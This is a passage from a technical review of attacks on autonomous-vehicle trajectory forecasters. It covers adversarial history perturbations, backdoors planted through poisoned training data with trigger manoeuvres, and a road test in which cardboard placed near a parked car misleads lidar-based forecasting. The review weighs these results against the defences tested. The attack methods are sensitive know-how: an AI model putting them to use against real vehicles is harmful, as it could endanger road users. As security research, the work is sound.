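| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 |

The last two models used different data or a different data split, so their lower rates do not show that they are more robust.

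The extrapolation problem is again part of the cause. Pedestrian datasets usually have a position every 0.4 seconds, so under a constant-velocity forecast, moving the last position by 4 centimetres moves the end of a 4.8-second forecast by 52 centimetres. In a crowd, that can be enough to reach a neighbour. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that their attack concentrated its changes on the last few positions, and that random noise did the most harm there. But extrapolation only explains why the altered person's forecast path swings towards someone. It doesn't explain why neither forecast changed to avoid the collision, as one should have if the model had learned avoidance.

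Forecasting models sometimes react to surrounding people. In one scene, an attack computed as if the neighbours' forecasts were fixed failed to cause a collision when the model ran normally, because the neighbours' forecasts moved out of the way. The ordinary attack succeeded in the same scene because it took those reactions into account. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single scene.

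In a second experiment, without an adversarial attack, the researchers set two simulated pedestrians on crossing paths, added small random noise and repeated the forecast 1,000 times for each possible moment of crossing. Both Social-LSTM and D-Pool often predicted a collision. The collision rate was high when the paths crossed early in the forecast, leaving little time to react, but it did not fall steadily for later crossings, which left plenty of time.

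The social-forces model, a much older method in which pedestrians repel one another according to hand-written rules, predicted no collisions on the original histories and had a collision rate of at most 1.3% on histories altered to fool the neural networks. Histories altered to fool one network also fooled the others, with collision rates of 41% to 88%. However, nobody searched for alterations that would fool the social-forces model, so 1.3% is not a worst-case figure. The model's rules also make it less accurate on ordinary data.

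### Training on the attack

Saadatnejad and colleagues then retrained D-Pool on a mixture of the original data and attacked histories, with a bound of 3 centimetres.

| D-Pool | ADE / FDE (m) | Collisions, original histories | Collisions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Retrained with random noise | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Retrained on the attack | 0.60 / 1.28 | 6.5% | 14.7% |

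Training on the attack cut collisions under attack by 60%, while training on noise hardly helped. On the original histories, the collision rate fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%, so the model mostly learned to resist this attack and only slightly to avoid collisions in general. Prediction error also rose by about 5%. These results are for 3-centimetre alterations, and the researchers do not report how the retrained model performs under 20-centimetre ones.

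Smoothing each history before the forecast reduced the original model's collision rate under the 20-centimetre attack from 88.0% to 61.6%. When the attacker accounted for the smoothing, the rate rose to 72.0%. Neither defence comes with a guarantee. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide one for pedestrian forecasters.

### Two forecasts can collide without either being wrong

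Suppose two people are walking at 1.4 m/s on paths that cross. In half of these meetings, the first person reaches the crossing point after 3 seconds and the second after 4. In the other half, the order is reversed. They never collide, but at 3.5 seconds each person is equally likely to be 0.7 metres past the crossing point or 0.7 metres short of it, so the average position of both is the crossing point itself. A model that predicts one path per person and minimises the squared error should therefore forecast a collision.

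The same problem arises for cars. Many forecasters are marginal, meaning they predict one road user at a time. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that marginal forecasts are made without checking whether the combined paths make sense, and that the usual benchmarks score each road user separately. Joint forecasters predict how several road users will move together. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) compares three ways to build them: recombining marginal forecasts, training on the error of the whole scene, and sampling complete scenes from a generative model. A collision within one scene predicted by a joint forecaster is much stronger evidence of a mistake than a collision between marginal forecasts.

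This ambiguity may explain some of the 7% to 16% collision rate on original histories. It is a less convincing explanation for the collision rates under attack, because shifting one person by 4 centimetres is unlikely to make it genuinely unclear who goes first in four out of five scenes.

### Deleting the road users who do not matter

Forecast collisions indirectly test whether a model responds to the right neighbours. To test this in *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five labellers watch each 20-second scene in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every road user whose presence would affect how a human drove the recording car. Labellers were told to mark a road user if unsure, and one vote was enough for it to count as relevant. On average, 13% of road users in a scene counted as relevant. Their average distance from the car was 28 metres, compared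 with 49 metres for all road users.

The researchers then deleted some road users and forecast the recording car's path, since the labels apply only to that car. They tested three forecasters, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, in six versions, and scored the best of six predicted paths. The first column of figures below gives the average absolute change in minADE.

| Deleted | Average change, all six versions (m) | Scenes where MultiPath++ improved |
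|---|---|---|
| All relevant road users | 0.145 | 42.7% |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 | 43.0% |
| Irrelevant ones, as many as there are relevant | 0.051 | 49.6% |
| All stationary road users | 0.089 | 51.0% |

Deleting all irrelevant road users changed minADE by 25% to 38%, depending on the model. In most scenes the change was at most 0.1 metres, but in some it was more than 1 metre and occasionally as much as 8 metres. MultiPath++'s overall minADE rose by only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because increases and decreases across scenes partly cancelled out.

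Deleting the relevant road users changed the models' error almost three times as much as deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. But deleting the relevant road users improved the forecast in 42.7% of scenes, which would be surprising if the models were using them well. For the two milder deletions, the share of improved scenes was close to half, as it would be if deleting a road user shifted the forecast in a random direction.

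One of the large changes occurred in a scene where MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road once the irrelevant vehicles were removed. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models infer where the road is from the vehicles on it, even though they also receive a detailed map. This explanation fits the results on bent roads, where forecasters made poor use of the map. The influence of irrelevant vehicles is also a security concern, because such vehicles would be convenient carriers for a trigger planted through training data.

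Randomly dropping stationary vehicles during training helped a little, reducing the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its clean minADE from 0.900 to 0.819. Training on more data also helped. The average change was 37% of the clean error with a tenth of the training set and 25% with all of it.

### How far to trust the labels

The labellers had to judge which road users were relevant, and they often disagreed. Of the road users counted as relevant, 24% had been marked by only one of the five labellers. The instructions also excluded indirect influence. If the car was fifth in a queue, labellers were expected to mark only the vehicle directly in front, even though a driver at the head of the queue could make everyone stop. Once the other vehicles are removed, the forecaster's input shows a car braking for no visible reason, so a change in the forecast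 might be reasonable.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, and also object that labellers judge road users one at a time, while the test removes all the supposedly irrelevant ones at once. They reran scenes in a pedestrian simulator without particular people, and the person under study often behaved differently once more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours were gone. Some of the changes in forecasts that Roelofs and colleagues measured may therefore be correct responses to a different scene. In the simulated scenes, most recent models were already partly resilient to the removal of irrelevant people, and struggled more with indirect influence.

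These objections weaken the benchmark but do not invalidate its results. The simulated pedestrians follow fixed avoidance rules and are much closer together than most cars, so group effects are probably stronger there than in traffic. Indirect influence between agents also cannot explain a predicted right turn where there is no road. The later paper *Curb Your Attention* (2024) presents a forecaster designed to identify which neighbours matter, and measures robustness with the same deletions.

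### Misleading forecasts of other vehicles

Deleting neighbours from the input shows whether they affect a forecast, but an attacker cannot delete anyone from the road. A driver who attacks by changing their own path may also cause the ego vehicle's forecaster to misjudge a third vehicle. Cao and colleagues measured this effect in their AdvDO experiments by scoring forecasts for the attacking vehicle separately from those for everyone else.

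Under attack, the average displacement error for the other road users was 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 metres with Trajectron++, compared with more than 3 metres for the attacking vehicle. If their errors without the attack were about the same as the attacking vehicle's, the attack raised them by only 11% and 5%. Cao and colleagues conclude that a vehicle's own motion is easier to exploit than its interactions with others.

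The small figures are averages over every other road user in the scene, including those too far away for the attacking vehicle to affect. If there were 20 others and the attack moved one forecast by 4 metres, the average would rise by 0.2 metres, which is the rise Cao and colleagues found for AgentFormer. The average could therefore understate the harm to a particular car that an attacker cares about. They do not report the spread across road users, so it is unclear whether this happened.

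In Zhang and colleagues' tests, prediction error under attack did not depend on the amount of surrounding traffic. The attacks altered only the target vehicle's own history, so these results are weak evidence about attacks made through a neighbour.

### Are neighbours ignored, or used badly?

One reading of these results is that forecasters mostly ignore neighbours. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, give the best evidence for it. They used Shapley values, which measure what one input contributes by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging the change in error:

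$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a combination that leaves out input $i$, and $v$ is the error with only those inputs. With two neighbours, the first one's value is the average of its effect alone and its effect when the second is already present.

On ETH-UCY, nuScenes and a set of Stanford University drone recordings, the most influential neighbour contributed almost nothing, and a random person added from another scene contributed about as much as a real neighbour. Removing all neighbours left Trajectron++'s minADE on nuScenes unchanged at 0.49. On recordings of professional basketball, however, removing the other players and the ball raised its error by 36%. Trajectron++ can therefore learn about interactions when the data contain plenty of them. In ordinary traffic, interactions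 are brief and rare, so a model can ignore them and still have a low average error.

The other reading is that forecasters use neighbours, but unreliably. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) applied Shapley values to newer forecasters, including the joint model BeTop. It compared three conditions: all neighbours, no neighbours, and only the neighbours that reduced the error according to their Shapley values. The figures are minADE in metres, and the scoring rules differ between datasets.

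| Forecaster | Data | All neighbours | None | Only the helpful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.667 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 1.221 | 0.912 |

Removing all neighbours raised the error by 6% to 8% on nuScenes and by 24% to 28% on Waymo data. These newer models clearly use information about neighbours. The test may exaggerate how much, though, because a model trained on busy scenes may also do badly on empty ones for other reasons.

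Jost and colleagues stress the last column, which suggests that many neighbours make the forecasts worse. That comparison is less informative than it looks because they used the recorded future to decide which neighbours were helpful. Keeping only the neighbours that happened to reduce the error would lower it even if their contributions were pure chance.

Their retraining test is better evidence. They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and checked which neighbours improved each copy's forecasts. The copies agreed hardly more often than chance, although a single copy's results were consistent across repeated runs. Neighbours reduce QEANet's error by only a few per cent, so many of their contributions are probably close to zero, and we should expect the copies to disagree about whether some neighbours help or hurt. But MTR, which gains much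 more from neighbours, showed a similar weakness when the researchers compared it with the human labels. Road users labelled relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to improve its forecasts, and those labelled irrelevant were no different from chance.

Deleting relevant road users changed MTR's error by 62%, while deleting irrelevant ones changed it by 13%. For the 2022 version of MultiPath++, the changes were 41% and 37%. MTR, the newer model, seems much better at identifying which road users matter, but worse at predicting what difference they will make. A module that limits how much information about neighbours reaches the rest of the network reduced sensitivity to both kinds of deletion by 6% to 13% in MTR and EDA. In MTR, it did not make retrained copies agree more with one another.

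On pedestrian recordings and nuScenes, older forecasters gained almost nothing from neighbours on average, although Saadatnejad and colleagues' attack shows that some still reacted to them in particular scenes. Forecasters trained on the larger Waymo dataset rely on neighbours far more, so a false neighbour history could harm their predictions more. Joint forecasting does not remove this problem. Roelofs and colleagues found that the joint version of SceneTransformer was more sensitive to irrelevant road users than the marginal version, at 34.5% of its clean error compared with 26.6%. BeTop, like the marginal models, did better when given only the neighbours that helped it.

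Newer pedestrian models may also depend more on the people around them. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) describes a forecaster that sorts neighbours into groups, and its accuracy drops when the groups are removed or assigned at random. Putting all the neighbours into one group gave the worst results. An attacker might cause a similar error by walking close enough to strangers to look like part of their group, but the paper does not test deliberate deception. None of the attacks in this section targeted a forecaster newer than AgentFormer (2021). The tests of newer models deleted neighbours, regrouped them or added random noise, so they do not show how much error a neighbour could cause on purpose.

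## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can change the training data can plant a backdoor in the forecaster. The attacks described so far instead search for inputs that an already trained forecaster handles badly. To plant the backdoor, the attacker pairs an unusual manoeuvre, the trigger, with a wrong future in some of the training scenes, and the model learns the pairing. Once the model is in a vehicle, the attacker performs the manoeuvre nearby to produce the wrong forecast. The trigger can come from a car that should have no bearing on the forecast, since forecasters already react to irrelevant neighbours.

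### Measuring a backdoor when the output is a path

A backdoored image classifier might label a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries a certain sticker. The label either flips or it doesn't, so counting successes is easy. A forecaster outputs a path, and no forecast will match the attacker's chosen path exactly. Write $f$ for the poisoned forecaster, $x$ for an ordinary scene, $x'$ for the same scene with the trigger added, $y$ for the path the road user took, $y^*$ for the path the attacker wants and $D$ for ADE or FDE. Three distances matter:

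$$\underbrace{D(f(x),y)}_{\text{clean error}}\qquad \underbrace{D(f(x'),y^*)}_{\text{distance from the attacker's path}}\qquad \underbrace{D(f(x'),y)}_{\text{error with the trigger}}$$

The attacker wants the prediction error on clean inputs to stay where it would be without poisoning, so that nobody notices, and the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target trajectory on triggered inputs to be small. The error against the true trajectory on triggered inputs shows only that the forecast was wrong, not that it followed the attacker's target.

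*BACKTIME* (2024), a study of general time-series forecasting, uses the first two measures. On one traffic-flow dataset, its attack cut the average distance from the planted pattern from 35.6 to 17.5, while clean error rose from 17.3 to 18.2.

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *IMPOSITION*, turned the first and third distances into rates that resemble those for classifiers. With $f_0$ for a model trained on clean data, they count a scene as a correct clean prediction or as a successful attack if, respectively,

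$$D(f(x),y)-D(f_0(x),y)<0.5\text{ m}\qquad\qquad D(f(x'),y)-D(f_0(x),y)>1\text{ m}$$

The second rule is weak because it accepts an error in any direction and doesn't check how the clean model would react to the same trigger. The researchers built their strongest triggers by searching for histories that already mislead a forecaster, so some of the measured success may come from an ordinary driving-time attack that would have worked without poisoning.

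### A braking car and a planted turn

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) compares several kinds of trigger on AutoBot, a transformer-based forecaster, using the nuScenes data. The attacker can rewrite between 5% (about 1,600) and 30% of the 32,186 training examples, including the future trajectories, but cannot influence the training procedure.

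The main trigger is a car that brakes to a stop over the two seconds of history. From an initial speed $v_0$, it has travelled

$$v_0\left(t-\frac{t^2}{2t'}\right),\qquad t'=2\text{ s}$$

by time $t$. This is a constant deceleration of $v_0/2$, or 5 m/s² for a car doing 36 km/h. At 72 km/h it would take 10 m/s², about the limit of tyres on dry tarmac, so an attacker could drive this trigger only at city speeds. The planted response was either similar braking or a right turn by a different vehicle, the target.

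The table gives average displacement error in metres for a planted braking response, with 30% of the examples poisoned and one forecast per scene.

| Trigger | Distance from the attacker's path | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | – | 3.5 |
| A vehicle 25 m ahead of or behind the target | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| A vehicle braking to a stop at a random position | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| A fixed pattern of slowing, speeding up and slowing again | 2.9 | 3.8 |

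Position alone makes a poor trigger. Cars are often 25 metres away by chance, and most of those scenes have a normal future, so the model receives contradictory examples and gets worse at both tasks. Ordinary traffic would also set off the backdoor. With only 10% of the examples poisoned, predictions were 5.6 to 5.9 metres from the attacker's path for the position triggers and 6.4 metres for the braking car.

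Triggers that combined cues worked much better. In one, a vehicle copied another's motion, and at 10% poisoning the clean error changed by no more than 5 centimetres. This trigger requires two coordinated cars, so Messaoud and colleagues concentrated on a composite trigger in which a car brakes at a set position behind the target. Although a car behind should rarely affect what the driver in front does, at 5% poisoning the trigger brought forecasts about as close to the attacker's path as normal forecasts are to the true path. It raised ADE, measured against the true path, from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the planted response was braking and to 4.6 metres when it was a turn. Clean error rose by less than a metre.

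The attacker's control is loose, however, because "about as close as normal" still means several metres off. Even when every training example contained the trigger and the planted braking, the error never fell below 2 metres. Messaoud and colleagues attribute this to the planted path varying with each car's speed and route. Tan and colleagues' driving-time attack steered forecasts far more precisely, though on models whose errors on clean data were implausibly low.

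minADE counts only the best path, so it would not detect poisoning that affects only the others. In a later version of the paper, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2024) proposed the miss rate as the attacker's goal. This metric records only whether each scene's forecast missed, so it also ignores where the forecast went.

### Poisoned scenes that look like normal traffic

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who spreads contaminated data without knowing the victim's model or training method. They set three conditions for a trigger: a car must be able to drive it, it must look like safe driving, and it must be rare enough that other drivers do not set it off. They build the poisoned scenes in two steps:

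1. Choose the histories of one or more malicious vehicles. The simple version copies the ego vehicle's behaviour or strings together separate driving patterns. The optimised version searches for histories that make a stand-in forecaster predict a false lane change or a false change of speed, within the limits of Zhang and colleagues' search attack.
2. Adjust those histories with a kinematic bicycle model so that the driving looks safe, while preserving their effect on training.

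The second step uses gradient alignment. Training moves a model's parameters along the gradient of its error on each example. The attacker computes the gradient $g_{\text{train}}$ that a poisoned scene would produce during normal training, and the gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$ that would teach the model the malicious forecast, then alters the scene to minimise

$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}$$

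The attacker's loss is zero when the gradient from the poisoned scene points the same way as the gradient towards the attacker's goal. The victim model then trains on this ordinary-looking scene and takes a step towards that goal. In the 2023 formulation, the poisoned scenes keep their normal futures, so an inspector would find no odd turns. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the later published attack as instead pairing the attacker's histories with malicious futures.

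The 2023 experiments used nuScenes with 5% of the data poisoned. The table gives the poisoned model's FDE in metres and the two rates based on FDE.

| Stand-in model | Victim | FDE without trigger | FDE with trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple version) | AgentFormer | 4.77 | 6.63 | 77% | 67% |
| None (simple version) | Trajectron++ | 4.88 | 9.12 | 73% | 64% |
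| AgentFormer | AgentFormer | 4.12 | 7.35 | 92% | 89% |
| AgentFormer | Trajectron++ | 4.21 | 7.23 | 91% | 82% |
| Trajectron++ | Trajectron++ | 4.57 | 9.62 | 90% | 81% |
| Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | 4.61 | 9.48 | 90% | 78% |

When the attacker's stand-in model differed from the target model, the attack succeeded against AgentFormer in 78% of scenes, down from 89%, while its success rate against Trajectron++ barely changed.

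Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2024), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, developed the method further. On the Argoverse data, an attack on the forecaster HiVT, using a different model as the stand-in, gave 95% clean accuracy and 91% attack success. The figures for MMTransformer were 84% and 79%. Poisoning raised HiVT's clean error from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, and the trigger raised its error to 3.67 metres. Tightening the clean threshold to 0.25 metres or raising the attack threshold to 2 metres left the corresponding rate at 84% or more. Some of the supplement's tables swap the columns for the two HiVT figures, 95.30 and 91.11, so it is unclear which threshold change lowered its rate more.

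### Looking for the poison

Messaoud and colleagues first used the map to look for cases where the car left the road. Planted turns raised the share of off-road cases from 5% to 9% when 10% of the data was poisoned, and to about 17% when 30% was. Both figures imply that roughly 45% of the planted turns left the road. An attacker could avoid this check by planting turns only where the road allows them. The check missed planted braking entirely because braking keeps the car on its original path.

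Messaoud and colleagues then tried hiding parts of the input during training. When they randomly removed three quarters of the other road users, forecasts at 10% poisoning stayed 7.5 metres from the attacker's path, only a metre closer than those of an unpoisoned model. Clean ADE rose by about 10 centimetres. They conclude that masking does not solve the problem, because the backdoor mostly survived at 30% poisoning. But an attacker is much less likely to control 30% of the training data than 10%, and at 10% masking was the most promising of their defences.

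Their third idea was to group the future paths into clusters and have people inspect a few from each. They calculated that fewer than 200 inspections would give a 99% chance of finding at least one planted path, even at 5% poisoning. Picking examples at random does better. If a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, the number needed is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is 90 examples at 5% and 459 at 1%. The abstract of the 2024 version accordingly states that none of the three defences beat inspecting random samples, although its conclusion still recommends clustering. All of these numbers assume that inspectors can recognise a planted path, which is doubtful for the natural-looking scenes of Pourkeshavarz and colleagues.

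Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested defences against their own attack. Activation clustering, which looks for poisoned examples as a separate group in the network's internal representations, reduced attack success on AgentFormer only from 89% to 87%. DP-SGD, a training method that limits how far any example can move the model and adds noise, lowered attack success to 85% but cut clean accuracy from 92% to 83%.

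Smoothing the training histories seems to weaken the backdoor, even though it barely lowers the attack success rate. In the supplement to *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, smoothing reduced attack success only from 91% to 88%, but it reduced the error added by the trigger from 2.92 metres to 0.76. With smoothing, the poisoned model's clean error was 2.18 metres, compared with 0.78 for an unpoisoned model trained the same way. A developer would notice an error almost three times as large as expected. Most of the 88% success rate probably reflects this worse performance on all scenes, which the success rule counts in the attacker's favour.

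Neither group reports testing fine-tuning, or further training of the finished model on a small set of trusted data. This is an obvious gap, because a company with its own recordings could easily fine-tune a model.

Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2025) tested a different defence in the journal version, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors*, which adds the Argoverse 2 data and the forecaster Wayformer. While the vehicle drives, the defence removes any neighbour that the model weights abnormally highly when forecasting the target. According to the abstract, this lowered attack success with no loss of clean accuracy. However, a car swerving into the target's lane also deserves a high weight, so the filter could remove it. Such scenes are rare, so these errors would barely change average accuracy.

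Poisoning may become harder to detect. The attack in *BadTime* (2025), another study of general time series, raised error on clean inputs by only 0.7% on average. Two detectors that partly separated *BACKTIME*'s poisoned data from clean data did little better than chance on *BadTime*'s inputs. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) places its pattern at a chosen later point in the forecast and leaves the rest accurate. A trajectory forecast altered this way could look normal for its first few seconds and then swerve.

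### Traffic as a trigger in other driving models

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that drive the car directly. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 10% of the data for agents that learn to drive from recordings, then tested them in a simulator. When two cars overtook the agent at once, one on each side, it turned sharply left and failed to reach its destination in every run. Without this trigger, it failed in 0% to 33% of runs depending on the map, close to the 0% to 23% for an agent trained on clean data.

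The first version of the attack also activated when only one car overtook. Adding similar manoeuvres with correct driving to the training data cut these false activations on the easiest map from 100% of runs to none. The attacker therefore has to plant more data to keep the trigger specific. Smoothing the trajectories cut the failure rate to between 21% and 31% when the planted action was braking, but did nothing against the sharp turn.

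*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, which predicts the next camera frames. The attack inserts an oncoming delivery rider into four frames but leaves the next four unchanged, with no rider. The model learns to leave the rider out of its predictions. For a planner, this could be worse than a falsely predicted lane change, because failing to brake for a rider is more dangerous than braking unnecessarily.

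### Who could plant the data

In all of these attacks, someone must get altered examples into a training set. Companies with large fleets collect most of their own data, so an outsider would have to compromise a supplier, an employee or the data pipeline. Messaoud and colleagues assume access to a share of the data, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues assume that the attacker distributes the data.

Chen and colleagues argue that the attacker could be a malicious annotator. They note that driving companies routinely pay outside firms to label recordings, and that the makers of nuScenes credit one such firm, Scale AI, for trajectory labels. An annotator could shift the boxes around a car, but that alone would not reproduce Messaoud and colleagues' examples. A forecaster's training examples overlap, so the same position is part of the future in one example and part of the history in a later one.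 Bending a car's track to plant a turn therefore also changes the later examples, whereas the experiments alter each example separately. An invented vehicle would also be missing from the camera and lidar recordings, so a company that kept them could compare them with the labels, though none of the defences above does this.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists interception of data during collection as a way to poison it. Attackers can also poison a model through federated learning, in which each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends the result to a server, which averages them. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) simulated 40 vehicles, four of them malicious. The server picked ten vehicles at random in each of 30 rounds, so at least one malicious vehicle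 would take part in about 70% of rounds. The model predicted the ego vehicle's own path from a camera image, and the attackers taught it to turn right when a red square appeared.

The square raised the model's error from 3.19 to 3.52. The change was modest partly because the attackers had bent only the last five of the path's 17 points. Under six defences that discard or limit suspicious contributions, the error still rose by between 0.06 and 0.39. The malicious vehicles poisoned only 30% of their own images, so their contributions looked much like everyone else's. Even where the error rose least, Garg and colleagues saw the planted turn in the forecasts. When a photograph of a road showed a person holding up the pattern on a laptop, the predicted path swung right.

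An attacker could also poison a public dataset, since many research groups train on the same few. But a company that combines public data with its own recordings would dilute the poisoned examples. In a training set of a million, 1,600 altered nuScenes examples would make up 0.16%, far below 5%, the lowest rate in either of the main studies.

None of these studies cites a poisoned forecaster outside the laboratory. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because a planted failure would look like any other forecasting error unless investigators recreated the trigger.

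## Road experiments with physical objects

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in which the attacker leaves a few ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard, near a car parked at the roadside. When a self-driving vehicle approaches, its lidar places the parked car slightly wrongly, and the forecaster predicts that the car will pull out. The attacker needs neither the access to training data required to plant a backdoor nor the precise control of a car required to drive a crafted path. This study is separate from the 2025 map attacks by Lou, Xu and colleagues.

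Lou and colleagues point out that a crafted path also assumes a particular speed for the ego vehicle. With a parked car, the attacker does not have to drive during the attack, but must still know the ego vehicle's detector, tracker and forecaster, and must drive a lidar-equipped car past the spot beforehand.

### From a shifted box to a braking plan

A lidar detector fits a box around each group of points that looks like a vehicle. Extra points from a nearby object change the car's apparent shape, so the detector may move or rotate the box. Lou and colleagues sampled 500 object positions around the parked car in each of 100 nuScenes scenes and in one scene they recorded themselves. The box mostly moved less than 1 metre along each axis, but in some cases its heading reversed.

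A stationary car appears to move when the error in its detected box changes between scans, for example because the ego vehicle sees the objects from a new angle as it approaches. A constant error of half a metre to the left would do little harm, because the tracker would still record the car as stationary, but in slightly the wrong place.

If the box jumps 0.5 metres towards the ego vehicle's lane between two positions recorded half a second apart, the tracker estimates a speed of 1 m/s. A constant-velocity forecast then puts the car 3 metres out of its parking space after 2.5 seconds. An ego vehicle 12 metres back and travelling at 18 km/h would be passing at about that moment, so its planner computes a collision and brakes or swerves.

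Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that a detection error has to recur across frames and change over time to produce a false forecast. If the vehicle combines several sensors, the error must also outweigh the correct readings. But forecasting can also help the attacker by turning an error about a car some distance away into a predicted conflict close to the ego vehicle.

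Predicting more movement is reasonable for a car that seems to have just moved half a metre, so the forecaster is not clearly at fault. These experiments test the detector, tracker and forecaster together, and the best fix may be in one of the first two.

### One position out of five

In Lou and colleagues' tests, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer received five past states of the parked car. The researchers used PGD to alter one state at a time, adding random noise to the others, so that the forecast came as close as possible to the ego vehicle's planned path. Without an attack, the average distance between the two paths was 6.3 metres. Altering the latest state reduced it to 2.7 metres for Trajectron++ and 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. Altering the oldest state only reduced AgentFormer's distance to 5.9 metres. Gibson and colleagues found the same dependence on the latest state in both models.

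The attacker can therefore plan for a single spot on the road. When the ego vehicle reaches that spot, its lidar scans the parked car and the objects from the same place regardless of speed. Speed affects only the earlier positions in the history.

The method has two stages. The first uses PGD on the forecaster to find a false position and heading that bring the forecast close to the ego vehicle's plan at a range of speeds. It searches only the kinds of error that objects had produced in the sampling. The second stage looks for an arrangement of objects that makes the detector report roughly that position and heading.

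Lou and colleagues tested this on 100 nuScenes scenes, at 0.5 to 1.5 times the recorded speed. When the attacker could query the driving system 2,000 times, the forecast for the parked car crossed the ego vehicle's planned path in 63% of cases. They call this the collision rate, but it counts predicted conflicts, not crashes. The ego vehicle's plan moved by 2.2 metres on average. Their method did better with 400 queries than a brute-force search with 2,000.

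With 100 queries, more than half of 400 plans changed to what Lou and colleagues class as a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. They counted a plan as a sudden brake if it fell more than 2 metres behind the original. A steady deceleration of 0.44 m/s² over a three-second plan is enough for that, and a passenger would hardly notice it, so the sudden-brake category probably includes some mild changes.

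### The test car

The researchers then repeated the attack on a road with their own test car, which had a 32-beam lidar and satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. They used two pieces of cardboard and a parked Tesla Model 3. They recorded one pass at 5 km/h, computed the arrangement from that recording, and drove past again at 5 and 10 km/h. They counted a run as a success if the ego vehicle's plan moved by more than 1 metre on average.

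| Cardboard | Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | Parked car on the left, 5 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Parked car on the left, 10 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Parked car on the right, 5 km/h | 4 of 5 |
| Two-stage method | Parked car on the right, 10 km/h | 5 of 5 |
| Two-stage method, shifted 0.1 m | Left, 5 km/h | 3 of 5 |
| Two-stage method, shifted 0.3 m | Left, 5 km/h | 1 of 5 |
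| Two-stage method | Left, 5 km/h, ego vehicle 1 m off its line | 5 of 10 |
| Brute-force search | Left, 5 and 10 km/h | 6 of 10 |
| Random positions | Left and right | 0 of 10 |

The attack succeeded in 18 of the 20 main runs, while randomly placed cardboard never worked, so the arrangement clearly matters. The advantage over brute force is less certain. On the left side, the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and brute force in 6 of 10, a gap that could easily be chance. The 20 runs also cover only two set-ups, both with the same parked car.

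The road test showed that the false forecast can be produced with physical objects, which the nuScenes experiments could not show because they used software to insert a few artificial points into recorded scans. On the road, the laser reflected off real cardboard, and the false forecast persisted despite sensor noise and small differences in the car's motion on each pass. An arrangement computed at 5 km/h also worked at 10 km/h.

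But the test car did not brake in response to the attack. Lou and colleagues recorded the sensor data during each pass and ran the driving software on the recordings afterwards, so the experiment showed only a change in the software's plan. Even a real emergency stop would have been harmless at these speeds, since a car braking at 6 m/s² stops from 10 km/h in about 0.6 metres.

The low speeds may also have helped the attack. The lidar scans ten times a second, so at 10 km/h the car moves 0.28 metres between scans and one scan always falls within 0.14 metres of the chosen spot. At 50 km/h it moves 1.4 metres, and the nearest scan can be up to 0.7 metres away. Even when a scan falls close to the spot, the effect may be brief. Lou and colleagues note that once the ego vehicle has passed the spot, the false position becomes one of the older ones in the history, and the vehicle may resume normal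 driving.

### Effects that last for several forecasts

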